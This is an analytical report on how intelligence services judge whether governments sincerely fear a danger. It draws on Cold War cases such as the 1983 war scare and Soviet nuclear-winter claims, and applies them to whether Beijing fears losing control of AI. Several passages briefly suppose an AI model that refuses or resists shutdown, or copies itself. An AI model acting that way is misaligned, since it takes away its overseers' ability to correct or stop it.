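Surveys show what officials are willing to tell a stranger. Intelligence services try to find out what officials tell one another, what they order subordinates to do and what they prepare in secret. If an American agency learned that Xi had privately asked whether engineers could shut down China's best model, and had then ordered a test, that would be much better evidence of fear than his Shanghai speech, because he would have had no foreign audience in mind.

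Outsiders can't yet check how well such reporting on AI works, since the files will probably stay secret for decades. But many American files from the 1980s are open, including judgements about whether Soviet leaders sincerely feared a surprise American attack and whether they believed nuclear war would wreck the climate. Soviet officers later gave their own accounts of both.

### What secret sources add, and how they mislead

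Secret orders are useful evidence of what a government believes because people have to spend time carrying them out, and the orders can't frighten foreign voters while they stay secret. By mid-1981 Moscow had secretly told officers of the KGB, its main intelligence service, to look worldwide for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, lists this order among the signs of real Soviet concern.

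Some American officials thought Moscow wanted the West to find its secret instructions. In July 1985, analysts at the intelligence agencies said they strongly doubted this, because Moscow could not have controlled when the documents surfaced or what they revealed.

Some invented numbers show how much the possibility of a plant matters. Suppose a frightened government would issue such an order with probability 0.6, and an unfrightened one would issue it out of routine caution with probability 0.2. Finding the order has a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves an analyst from 50% to 75%. If there is a further 0.1 chance that an unfrightened government would plant the order to fool foreigners, the ratio falls to 2 and the estimate to 67%. (It should fall a little more, because a government that plants a document makes sure somebody finds it.)

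The Soviet military practised deception, at least about its weapons. Andrian Danilevich, a general who spent decades on the Soviet General Staff, told an American interviewer that in the 1970s the military had pretended to be further ahead in nuclear and other advanced technology than it was. The interview is in *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, a collection from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

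Honest sources can also mislead by repeating what they have heard. A Chinese official who reports that colleagues are worried about runaway AI may only be relaying the November essay in *Qiushi*. An agency's instructions to its officers can have a similar effect. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who defected in 1985, said that the London station dutifully answered Moscow's requests for signs of attack, and that its reports then reinforced the fears behind those requests.

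It is also hard to find people who can judge a technical claim. An agent might report that a model in a Chinese laboratory had "refused to shut down", which could describe a system resisting its operators or a badly written script. The agent's handler probably couldn't tell which. American intelligence had a similar problem in 1984. Most of its warning specialists were military officers on two-year postings who weren't trained in Soviet affairs, and the Soviet experts who usually won arguments with them seldom knew much about warning.

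### The war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s Soviet officials said, in public and in secret, that the United States might be planning a nuclear first strike. In early November 1983 NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet response was unprecedented for this exercise. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and Moscow sent its intelligence officers in Western countries special requests to report any unusual military activity.

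Six months later, American agencies judged in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984) that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States". They saw no preparations for war across the Soviet forces and no tone of fear in Soviet diplomatic messages. The Soviets had also passed up some chances to escalate, such as when one of their tankers hit a mine off Nicaragua. The analysts thought the talk of war was mainly propaganda to discredit American policy, and that human sources were hearing it repeated inside the Soviet security services. They repeated the judgement in August in almost the same words.

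The advisory board reviewed hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews before it disagreed. Much of the evidence was the same:

| Evidence | Analysts in 1984 | Advisory board in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Air units on alert during Able Archer | Only selected units, so Moscow did not expect an attack | The Soviets had previously done such things only in real crises |
| Orders to watch for a first strike | An echo of propaganda | A response to real fear among key leaders |
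| More frequent and complex exercises | Long-term training plans | A new emphasis on surviving a sudden attack |
| Soldiers no longer sent to help with the harvest | In line with plans that had evolved over years | Last seen before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 |
| No general preparation for war | No fear of imminent attack | Weak evidence, since American systems were poor at detecting slow preparations |

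The alert is an example of how thin the evidence was. American analysts learned of some of the heightened readiness only weeks after the exercise. When they had no information about a unit, they assumed its readiness had not changed, and then treated the small number of units known to be on alert as proof that Moscow was calm.

They also put much weight on the lack of general preparation. Suppose frightened leaders would order visible preparations 95% of the time and unfrightened ones 1% of the time. Seeing none would cut an analyst's estimate that the leaders were afraid from 50% to 5%. But leaders who fear an attack may not want to provoke it, and some intelligence officials later told the board that the Soviets might have been preparing quietly, without raising tensions. If frightened leaders would order visible preparations only 40% of the time, seeing none would cut the estimate only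 to 38%.

In June 1984 William Casey, the director of central intelligence, sent Ronald Reagan a dissenting view, with a list of indicators that included delayed troop rotations, longer tours of duty and tractor plants converted to make tanks. Casey pointed out that many of these steps were expensive or made soldiers and consumers unhappy, "adding thereby a dimension of genuineness to the Soviet expressions of concern". This is essentially the argument from sunk costs, though a government that only wanted a stronger army might have taken the same steps.

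Reagan found the list alarming. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, asked why the Soviets had not raised the fear through diplomatic channels if it was real. The question was fair, but Moscow might have kept quiet to avoid looking weak. In a clear case of mirror imaging, McFarlane also found it hard to believe that anyone could fear an American attack, because Americans knew the idea was preposterous.

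Allies also had trouble being heard. The British Foreign Office was sure that something was wrong, and Britain's ambassador raised the matter with the State Department. The official who prepared the department's briefing told the board that the briefing was meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected London of using the scare to get Reagan to soften his language and delay new missiles in Europe. The United States also removed every mention of Able Archer from its estimate before giving it to NATO, according to the National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents. The allies who had taken part in Able Archer therefore couldn't use their knowledge of the exercise to check the American estimate.

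The board mainly criticized analysts for not setting out each explanation with its probability and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. It accepted that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have judged propaganda, or a power struggle in the Kremlin, more likely than real fear. Suppose analysts had put the chance of real fear at 20%, the harm from ignoring it at 100, and the harm from taking propaganda seriously at 10. The expected harm would then be 0.2 × 100 = 20 from ignoring the fear and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from taking propaganda seriously. A president with those numbers would tell the armed forces to run their exercises more carefully, even though the fear was probably not real. The officers running Able Archer had no such guidance, but they prudently did not raise their own readiness when they noticed the Soviet alert.

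New information moved the agencies part of the way towards the board's view. Gordievsky brought documents from KGB headquarters, and in 1987 other sources described VRYAN, a KGB computer model meant to warn Moscow when the Soviet Union had become weak enough to invite attack. In a tightly restricted annex to a 1988 estimate, the agencies accepted that the reporting on VRYAN was reliable and that the collection effort came from "high-level political concern". In the widely distributed estimate that December, they still doubted that the fear was genuine, because Soviet leaders had not taken certain precautions. An official's view of the war scare could therefore depend on which document they were cleared to read.

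Historians still disagree about whether the war scare was real. The National Security Archive (2015) says the board's report shows that it was. War on the Rocks (2021) criticised accounts of Able Archer as a near miss for concentrating on one passage in a memorandum by Leonard Perroots, then a senior intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe. The historian Miles describes scholars who argue that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise hid an attack and never considered striking first. Soviet motives were also disputed from the start. In an early 1984 memo quoted by the National Security Archive (2014), the acting CIA director, John McMahon, wrote that Soviet leaders had previously used international tension to mobilise their people.

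Soviet testimony doesn't settle how seriously Moscow feared war in 1983. A former missile officer recalled that his and other nuclear forces went on combat alert and senior commanders constantly monitored the exercise, though he never came close to launching. The National Security Archive (2018), which published his account, found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, told an American interviewer in 1991 that war had not seemed imminent and that Gordievsky's revelations were "self-serving falsifications". Danilevich remembered great tension, especially in 1983, but no war scare in the General Staff. He thought the KGB exaggerated military dangers because it didn't understand them.

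Akhromeev and Danilevich had reasons to make the General Staff look level-headed. In another interview, Akhromeev said he did not remember Able Archer, but that the Soviets had considered two other NATO exercises, Autumn Forge and Reforger, the most dangerous. The National Security Archive notes that Soviet officials might not have known Able Archer by that name, so his failure to remember it is poor evidence that nobody was worried.

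But Akhromeev was right that Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London, would not have known what the General Staff was thinking. Gordievsky's documents show what KGB headquarters ordered and support the view that the orders had political backing, but they can't show how every leader judged the danger. Similarly, an American agent inside China's state security ministry could report what Chen Yixin's officers were told to look for, but might never learn what Xi feared.

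The two sides were also partly answering different questions. In 1984 analysts denied that Soviet leaders expected *imminent* war. In 1990 the board concluded that those leaders thought the chance of an American first strike was *growing*. Both could be true, and later evidence fits that combination fairly well. The analysts may have been right that Soviet leaders didn't expect imminent war, but they were far too sure that the rest was propaganda. They said they were confident even though they admitted having too little information about how Soviet leaders thought and how those leaders interpreted American exercises.

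Analysts can make the same mistake when judging whether a leader fears AI. Xi might think there is no chance of losing control of AI this year but a serious chance within ten years. An analyst who found no emergency measures in Chinese laboratories could correctly infer that Xi sees no immediate danger, but would be wrong to conclude that his warnings were propaganda.

### Nuclear winter

The theory that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet became prominent in 1983, and Soviet scientists quickly endorsed it. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), prepared with help from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department's intelligence staff, examined whether Moscow believed the science or was exploiting it. The case has a lot in common with AI because the danger was new, the science was uncertain, and a state that trailed its rival in computing was urging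 everyone to take the danger seriously.

The assessment's authors thought Moscow was mainly exploiting the idea, and they gave detailed reasons:

- **Speed.** Soviet scientists probably got the basic data at an American meeting in April 1983. By August they had a finished report, printed in English, for a conference in Italy. Such work normally took years in the Soviet Union.
- **People.** The work was led by a mathematician, Vladimir Aleksandrov, and about 20 colleagues at a computer centre who knew little about climate. The state weather service, which had more expertise, was mostly left out.
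- **Quality.** The Soviet model assumed about 700 million tons of smoke, against 100 to 300 million in the American study it drew on, and had the smoke and dust absorb all the sunlight instead of the more reasonable 50% to 70%. It produced a temperature drop of about 40°C over the United States, while comparable Western models found about 10°C.
- **Candour.** Soviet scientists admitted these errors in private but went on presenting the results as certain.
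- **Audience.** In autumn 1984 the subject came up about once a week in Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreigners. At some conferences, foreign guests arrived to find that their Soviet hosts had already drafted the final report.

This is good evidence that the Soviet government was running a propaganda campaign. It is much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders didn't believe in nuclear winter, because a government can exaggerate a danger that it also takes seriously. The assessment says at the front that the leaders' private views "are not known", but a page later it says that Soviet officials' public statements differed widely from their private beliefs. As support, it says that *scientists* had privately admitted large uncertainties. Those scientists could have been honest about their doubts while the foreign minister, who had reportedly been briefed on the subject, was badly frightened.

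The assessment was more careful than the war scare estimates in specifying what evidence would change its conclusions. A Soviet government that took nuclear winter seriously might stockpile about a year's food in case crops failed, whereas its planners had previously prepared for about 30 days of fallout. It might choose targets that were less likely to burn, use smaller and more accurate warheads, and approve experiments with large fires, which senior officials had so far refused. Most of these steps would be expensive or awkward, and none would make good propaganda abroad, so they would be much better evidence of sincere belief than another conference paper.

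According to the same paper, however, a convinced Soviet leadership might do none of this. Soviet strategy relied on massive strikes, which the theory implied would be suicidal, so officials would demand a standard of proof that nobody could meet. Moscow would also be unwilling to cut its arsenal unless the United States made similar cuts. If so, the absence of changes shows little about what Soviet leaders believed. An analyst today would face the same problem if Chinese officials accepted the argument about runaway AI but insisted on more proof because acting on it would mean falling behind the United States.

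In 1984 American agencies had found no secret Soviet research on nuclear winter, but later testimony complicated that picture. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst who had served on the General Staff, said Soviet analysts discussed the idea, though not by that name, years before American scientists published it. Danilevich added that in the early 1980s Fidel Castro urged Moscow to take a harder line, including nuclear strikes, until the General Staff explained the "ecological consequences for Cuba" of a Soviet attack on the United States.

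A private warning to an ally has no value as propaganda in the West, so the Castro story suggests that Soviet officers believed nuclear war would do terrible environmental damage. But the officers badly wanted to calm Castro down, which gave them a strong reason to describe the damage vividly. "Ecological" might also have meant radioactive fallout rather than smoke and cold. The testimony is therefore better evidence of a belief in environmental disaster in general than of a belief in Aleksandrov's model. The American agencies' judgement about the propaganda campaign has held up. They were also right to say that they didn't know what the leaders thought, and should have said no more on that question.

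### What Soviet officers said afterwards

As the Cold War ended, John Hines of BDM, a Pentagon contractor, and his colleagues interviewed Soviet officers, analysts and weapons designers, including Danilevich, Akhromeev and Tsygichko. *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995) compared these accounts with what American officials had inferred at the time.

The interviewers tried to question people alone, so that colleagues wouldn't intimidate one another, and interviewed the most knowledgeable several times over three or four years. Many subjects disliked tape recorders, so only some records are transcripts. Others come from notes or are summaries an interviewer wrote from memory. Hines recorded one 90-minute conversation with Danilevich in December 1990 only in notes.

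The Americans had been right on some important points. The interviews confirmed that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war and wanted more missiles than the United States had. Former American officials told the team they had seen the Soviets as cautious and as believers in deterrence, and the Soviet testimony mostly supported this view.

The study found three large errors in other American assessments. They exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness. They also came to understate the chance that Moscow would strike first if it thought an American attack was coming, which might have led a president to take a fatal risk in a crisis. And they were wrong about who decided how many missiles to build. Several witnesses said that the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, and that its managers resisted cuts because workers would lose their jobs. The number of missiles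 therefore partly reflected the industry's influence, rather than any wish in the Kremlin to fight. This argument did not fully persuade Andrew Marshall, who commissioned the study, so it shouldn't be treated as settled.

The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a collection of essays on the agency's Soviet analysis, describes how American analysts tended to see Soviet aims as mainly offensive, and so overlooked how far Soviet forces might be responding to American ones. The Soviets made a similar error. They saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos were close together and had relatively little protection, and concluded that the missiles must be meant for a first strike because they would not survive one.

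A stolen American war plan might not have corrected Soviet misjudgments of American intentions. American plans included an option to strike first on unequivocal warning of a Soviet attack, which a Soviet spy could have read as proof of aggression. A contingency plan shows what a government would do in certain circumstances, but it is weak evidence that the government expects them. Chinese plans for disabling a runaway model would be similarly ambiguous, though the lack of any plan would be informative.

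Danilevich described how secret Soviet studies came to play down the damage of nuclear war. In 1972 the General Staff told Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of industry. Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. His hand trembled, and he asked several times whether this was just an exercise. Danilevich wrote a summary of the study's findings, but his superiors never circulated it because they thought it would damage morale. In later studies, officials made nuclear war look more survivable by assuming, for example, that more warheads would fail or miss.

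An American agent who stole one of those later studies would have obtained a genuine top-secret document, not written for foreigners, that understated Soviet planners' fear of nuclear war. Officials may soften internal papers because they write them for their superiors. A Chinese laboratory might tell Beijing that its model is easier to control than its engineers believe, and a foreign service that intercepted the report would be falsely reassured too.

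The witnesses also contradicted one another, even though they had held senior jobs in the same state and were speaking when there was much less reason to hide anything. Akhromeev said that the Soviet Union never intended to use nuclear weapons first. Gelii Batenin, who had worked for him, said that Soviet forces would have wanted to strike first if they saw NATO preparing to launch. These statements are consistent if striking an enemy who is about to fire doesn't count as first use. The accounts of a system for launching missiles automatically after an attack are harder to reconcile. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union had abandoned it as too dangerous, while several others said that the Soviet Union had deployed it.

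### Which evidence held up

Secret collection worked best for establishing what a government had ordered. The KGB's instructions were genuine, and several sources independently confirmed the effort behind them. Technical specialists were also good at spotting exaggerated science. In both cases there was something to check, a document in the first and a climate model in the second.

The weakest evidence was analysts' inferences about what leaders thought, drawn from the size of an arsenal or from preparations the analysts hadn't seen. Interviews years later helped explain why officials had acted, which the documents rarely do, but they were poor evidence of exactly what had happened and of anything that embarrassed the speaker's own institution.

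For AI, this suggests that an agency should first look for orders, such as an instruction to keep a model off a network or to rehearse shutting it down, and then ask who issued them and why. Counting data centres would be a poor substitute because provinces and companies have their own reasons to build them, as Soviet missile factories had for building missiles.

These cases can't provide a success rate for intelligence on sincerity, because it isn't clear how to score them. The 1984 war scare estimates may have been right that Soviet leaders didn't expect imminent war but wrong about their broader fear. The nuclear winter assessment was right about propaganda, but nobody knows what every Soviet leader believed. The Hines study covers dozens of judgements over twenty years, so it can't be scored as a single case.

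The cases aren't independent either, because all three concern American views of the Soviet Union and have Danilevich as a witness. Historians also study them because they are controversial, while routine judgements that proved correct get less attention. Adding the secret Soviet biological weapons programme would change the picture again.

Three cases would be far too few to estimate a success rate, even if each were a clear, independent success or failure. With one success in three, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

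## How analysts misread the other side

In 1984, Robert McFarlane found it hard to believe that Moscow feared an American attack because he was reasoning from what Americans knew about themselves. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who studied how analysts think, called this kind of reasoning mirror imaging. Analysts do it when they fill a gap in their knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as their own would in the same position. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects Heuer's essays on such errors.

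The chapter *Keeping an Open Mind* gives two nuclear examples. In 1977 many American intelligence officials dismissed evidence of a South African test site because South Africa had no enemy it could usefully bomb. Those who knew least about the country were especially likely to dismiss the evidence. Before India tested a nuclear weapon in 1998, American experts assumed that fear of American sanctions would stop its new government from doing so.

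Mirror imaging can lead analysts to misread China in opposite directions. An American who fears an intelligence explosion may assume that Chinese scientists who have read the same papers fear one too, while an American who sees AI as a race may assume that Beijing is racing too. Analysts can also misjudge how fear would show, for instance by expecting frightened Chinese officials to sign open letters and start charities as frightened Americans do.

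Wishful thinking is believing something partly because one wants it to be true. Someone who has spent years working for a treaty on AI has an obvious reason to hear real fear in Xi's sentence about loss of control. Wishful thinking can also favor a grim belief. An American executive who wants to keep building AI may prefer to believe that China is racing, because then slowing down would be pointless.

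In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that people fit new information to what they already believe, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident. He thought this can be rational, since a scientist who revised a theory after every odd measurement would get nowhere, but that officials and scholars usually change their minds too slowly. He also noted that Winston Churchill, who was right about the Nazis, had not weighed each of their actions with an open mind. An analyst who turns out to be right about Beijing may have reasoned no better than analysts who were wrong.

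### What leaders and agencies look at

Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judged an adversary's long-term intentions in three periods, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Yarhi-Milo proposed that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different things, and called this the selective attention thesis. Leaders rely on their own theories and on vivid information, above all their impressions of people they have met, while agencies rely on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons. Two other theories predicted that observers would respond to actions that involved sacrifice or risk for the adversary, or to changes in military strength.

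| Period | What leaders relied on | What agencies relied on |
|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions abroad, which Jimmy Carter and his advisers interpreted differently | Soviet forces and the strategic balance |
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | For Reagan and his secretary of state, Soviet reforms, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and meetings with Soviet leaders | Soviet forces; they did not revise their view until mid-1989 |
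| Britain on Germany, 1934–39 | Germany's conduct, Hitler's writings and his private assurances | The pace of German rearmament |

Even acts that required sacrifice did not settle the arguments. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 convinced Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the invasion an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. A decade later, Reagan's former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still thought that neither the Soviet withdrawal nor a very favourable missile treaty showed that Moscow had given up its aggressive aims.

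Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, is the clearest case of apparent wishful thinking. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon". Cabinet colleagues pointed to Hitler's broken promises, but Chamberlain had a strong motive to believe Hitler's assurances because his policy could succeed only if German aims were limited. Reagan also trusted his impressions of an adversary, and his judgement of Mikhail Gorbachev looks far better in hindsight. Yarhi-Milo does not assess whose judgements were right, but these two cases suggest that personal impressions have some value even though they can mislead badly.

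If Trump and Xi both attend the G20 in December, they will have met four times in 2026, as many times as Reagan and Gorbachev met in two and a half years. Yarhi-Milo's account suggests that those meetings could influence Trump's view of Xi's sincerity more than anything in *Qiushi*, while American agencies would be counting China's chips and data centres.

Intelligence agencies can reason in a circle when they infer a rival's intentions from its capabilities. Yarhi-Milo found that American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those projections. An analyst today could assume that China is racing to develop AI, conclude that it must have hidden data centres, and cite those data centres as proof that it is racing.

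The study covers only observers who worked for Western democracies, because the archives of other governments are too closed. It therefore offers no direct evidence of how Beijing judges Washington.

### Whether costly signals change minds

In a conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) studied a similar question statistically. The technology for making nuclear fuel can also make material for bombs, so other governments have to guess what a country with that technology wants. Fuhrmann listed 31 countries that acquired it and examined how often neighbours and major powers threatened or used force against them between 1945 and 2000, leaving out countries that had openly tested a bomb. Each of the 9,857 observations in the main analysis covered one possible attacker and one target in one year.

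Fuhrmann tested three costly signals and one fact about the leader:

| What other governments could see | Risk of being targeted, simple comparison | After controlling for other factors |
|---|---|---|
| A public promise to build a bomb in the past five years | About twice as high | No significant effect |
| Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 40% lower | No significant effect |
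| Large investment in nuclear power | Nearly 30% lower | No significant effect |
| A leader who had once been a rebel | Three times as high | 67% higher |

The controls included distance, trade, military strength, democracy and past disputes. Fuhrmann concluded that governments seem to judge intentions more by who leads a country than by the costly signals it sends.

That conclusion depends on inferring beliefs from threats and attacks, but a government might believe that its neighbour wanted a bomb and still decide that attacking was too dangerous. Treaty ratification could also have a large effect even though the estimate isn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% lower odds of a dispute to about 60% higher odds.

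The result is also hard to apply to the United States and China because they are rivals. When Fuhrmann looked only at rivals, the sample shrank to 855 observations and even the leader's rebel past had no significant effect. Fuhrmann suggests that suspicion between rivals may outweigh everything else.

Both studies describe how officials judge a rival, not how they should, which is what likelihood ratios address, so neither study shows that costly signals are poor evidence. But a frightened government that gives up something valuable can't count on its rival noticing, or on the rival's president and intelligence agencies drawing the same conclusion.

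### Three Western readings of China

Western writers hold roughly three views of China's position on AI. Some think Beijing shares the fear of losing control of AI and is open to an agreement. Others, including the experts who long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", think it mainly wants useful applications and social stability. A third group thinks it is racing to AGI while talking about safety.

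Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that China is pursuing AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city published measures that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and in April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme with its own list of AGI subfields. Johnson also argues that China pursues advanced research and wide deployment together, so its enthusiasm for applications does not mean it is indifferent to AGI.

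The Wire China also called the "not AGI-pilled" view a misconception, after the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 surprised people who had thought Chinese laboratories were behind or weren't aiming for the frontier. Those models are good evidence of what the laboratories can do, weaker evidence of what Beijing wants, and very little evidence of whether it fears AI could escape human control.

The three readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. A government could want AGI, fear losing control of it, put most of its effort into factories and hospitals, and still welcome a treaty. Johnson's evidence mostly concerns ambition and the optimists' mostly concerns willingness to talk, but neither directly measures fear.

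### Testing an optimistic text and a sceptical one

MIRI's July 2026 memo illustrates the optimistic reading. It presents 12 items as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI, and a reader could easily mistake them for 12 signs that China fears losing control of AI. Seven are official statements or agreements. Only two of those, Xi's Shanghai speech and Zhang Jun's 2023 remarks at the UN, refer to people losing control of AI in general in the words that MIRI quotes or summarises. A third covers only nuclear weapons. The other four call for cooperation, rules or responsible development, or warn against reckless competition. Zeng Yi appears in four of the five remaining items, so those five are far from independent.

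MIRI also omits the complaints about foreign technology restrictions that Xi and Zhang made in the same speeches. Someone could just as easily compile a discouraging list from Chen Yixin's six dangers, the CAC chief engineer's dismissal of large models as overhyped, the Huawei chairman's doubts about how advanced Chinese AI was, and Xi's call to the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI, which Johnson cites.

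The second list would show that the first was a selection, but putting them side by side still wouldn't show how common each kind of remark is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials and prominent scientists made 400 public remarks about AI. If the leadership feared losing control, 15% of the remarks would express that fear, and if it did not, 8% would. There would be 60 such remarks in the first case and 32 in the second, so MIRI could fill its list either way. But if an analyst drew 40 remarks at random and found six that expressed the fear, the likelihood ratio would be about 3, enough to raise an estimate from 50% to 75%. (It would be lower in practice, because officials repeat one another.)

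Long lists of evidence can also make readers overconfident. In an experiment described in Heuer's CIA book, eight experienced horse-racing handicappers predicted 40 past races, first with 5 pieces of information about each horse and then with 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but their confidence kept rising. Heuer argued that more detail on a familiar point rarely improves a judgement, while news that changes an important fact can. If a government has already given a dozen speeches calling for global rules, a thirteenth would only add detail on a familiar point.

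Johnson's article has a different weakness, which is that its argument can be made to fit almost any Chinese statement. Xi didn't mention AGI in a 2018 speech on AI, but Johnson writes that the speech presupposed AGI ambitions. When the industry ministry discussed "general large models" for manufacturing in June 2025, Johnson took this to mean that AGI had become part of industrial strategy. Johnson also counts general AI contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui as evidence, although both had "Innovation Application" in their names and would fit the applications reading just as well.

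Johnson also doesn't count official promises to keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" against the thesis, interpreting them as the Party's priorities for internal security and political-military integration. If Johnson would see Xi as pursuing AGI whether or not Xi mentioned it, Xi's speeches can't provide much support for the claim. The institute and the Beijing city measures are better evidence, because officials could have chosen other goals. Contrary evidence would include the Chinese scientists who doubt the technology, among them Zhu Songchun, who heads the institute.

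### Chinese readings of American warnings

Many Chinese commentators interpret American warnings about AI as a way to contain China. This suspicion of American motives predates the warnings. In 2013 Yarhi-Milo quoted a report that Beijing saw recent American policy as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". When Amodei asked for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, people who held that belief saw what they expected to see. They were right that he wanted to hold China back, but that did not mean his fear was insincere.

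Analysts can fit evidence to the containment reading as easily as to Johnson's thesis. A Chinese analyst can explain a warning about AI as containment if it comes with chip controls and as marketing if it doesn't. The statement by employees of frontier AI companies is harder to explain, because they wanted tools to slow work in their own industry. It is also harder to explain why Trump called the warnings a hoax, since the president would be the obvious person to promote them if Washington were using AI risk as a tactic against China.

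Mirror imaging may contribute to the error. A Chinese analyst who is used to companies following the Party's lead might read an essay by an American chief executive as government policy. But the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models only three months before Amodei published his essay. Zhang observes that Chinese analysts often miss the depth of American conviction, which also suggests mirror imaging if they assume Americans are as pragmatic as themselves.

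Wishful thinking can also mislead analysts. Chinese officials who are promoting AI in factories and hospitals would find it convenient if Americans had invented the danger. Americans who dismiss Chinese warnings as propaganda have the same incentive, because doing so lets them keep building AI.

### Remedies and whether they work

The best-known remedy is Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

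Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, show how ranking hypotheses by how little the evidence contradicts them can go wrong. Suppose five pieces of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 against one hypothesis, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 against another. The second ranks higher because only the negative ratings count, although hardly anything supports it. On AI, the method could favour a vague hypothesis such as "Beijing has no settled view" because little evidence could contradict it.

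In one experiment, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated which of four tribes a detained man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. Half of them, chosen at random, were trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and used it for the task. They were better than the other analysts at recognising which facts were useful, but their final estimates were slightly less accurate.

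The trained and untrained groups differed less in method than the comparison suggests. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) report in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* that 80% of the untrained group arranged the information in a similar table without being told to, and that most of the trained group ignored the rule about counting only negative evidence.

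In an experiment with 161 university staff and students, Dhami and colleagues found that an ACH-style table did not reduce confirmation bias, here meaning reliance only on evidence that supports a hypothesis. Giving each hypothesis its own row instead of its own column did reduce the bias. They also found that most of 62 Dutch military analysts did not show it.

A simple statistical correction did much better in the British trial. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they followed basic rules, such as adding up to 100%, and then averaged them across analysts. The two steps together cut the average error by 61%. An agency could do the same with the four hypotheses about a government that voices fear of AI. The improvement would probably be smaller, because the tribes exercise had a correct answer and gave everyone the relevant facts. Averaging can't remove an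 error that every analyst shares, such as one caused by a mistranslated speech.

Another remedy is to write down in advance what would count against one's view. *Keeping an Open Mind* warns that analysts who can't think of anything that would change their minds may be too entrenched to see contrary evidence. For the three readings of China, such a list might begin like this:

| Reading | What should count against it |
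|---|---|
| Beijing shares the fear and wants an agreement | It refuses a checkable mutual slowdown that would not widen the American lead |
| Beijing cares only about applications and stability | It pays for research on stopping models that copy themselves, and delays products to use the results |
| Beijing is racing and only talks about safety | It holds back a leading model because the model resisted shutdown, without asking anything in return |

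The case for doing this comes mainly from past failures. The same chapter describes Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks. Whenever reports of enemy preparations contradicted analysts' assumptions about the enemy's strategy, the analysts kept their assumptions without re-examining them. A written list might have made someone re-examine them, but the study doesn't prove that it would have. Training in ACH does not seem to create the habit. In the British trial, trained analysts who named future evidence to watch for were as likely to choose evidence that would confirm their view as evidence that would contradict it.

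Separate teams are meant to stop colleagues from sharing a blind spot. Heuer describes a CIA office that sent each report to three accomplished analysts from other branches who didn't specialise in the subject, because outsiders were better at spotting hidden assumptions. He gives no test of the results. The success of averaging judgements offers some indirect support for using separate teams, provided they reach their judgements separately before comparing them.

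Asking one team to consider both sides may not be enough to remove its bias. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes experiments in which people played expert witnesses for the defence or the prosecution. Telling them to weigh evidence on both sides did not reduce their bias towards the side that had hired them, and neither did giving them alternative scenarios. An analyst in a ministry that wants chip controls, or at an institute that wants a treaty, may be similarly biased towards their employer's position.

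Native-language readers would notice some errors, such as an English digest leaving out Xi's sentence on loss of control, or a translation overlooking that *tongyong* can simply mean "general-purpose". They may also recognise a stock phrase that a translator has made sound new. But knowing Chinese isn't enough to determine what a text implies. Johnson quotes the Chinese wording for most of the article's main claims, and readers who agree on every translation could still disagree about whether a plan for "general large models" is a plan for AGI. An agency would do better to have two such readers with opposing views, and ask each to write down what the text says before they discuss what it means.

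## How often words and conduct diverge, and which acts are hardest to fake

Readers who agree on what Xi's Shanghai speech means may still disagree about how to weigh it against China's conduct. For example, Chinese regulators allow companies to publish models that nobody can later withdraw, which some readers may call hypocrisy and others ordinary politics.

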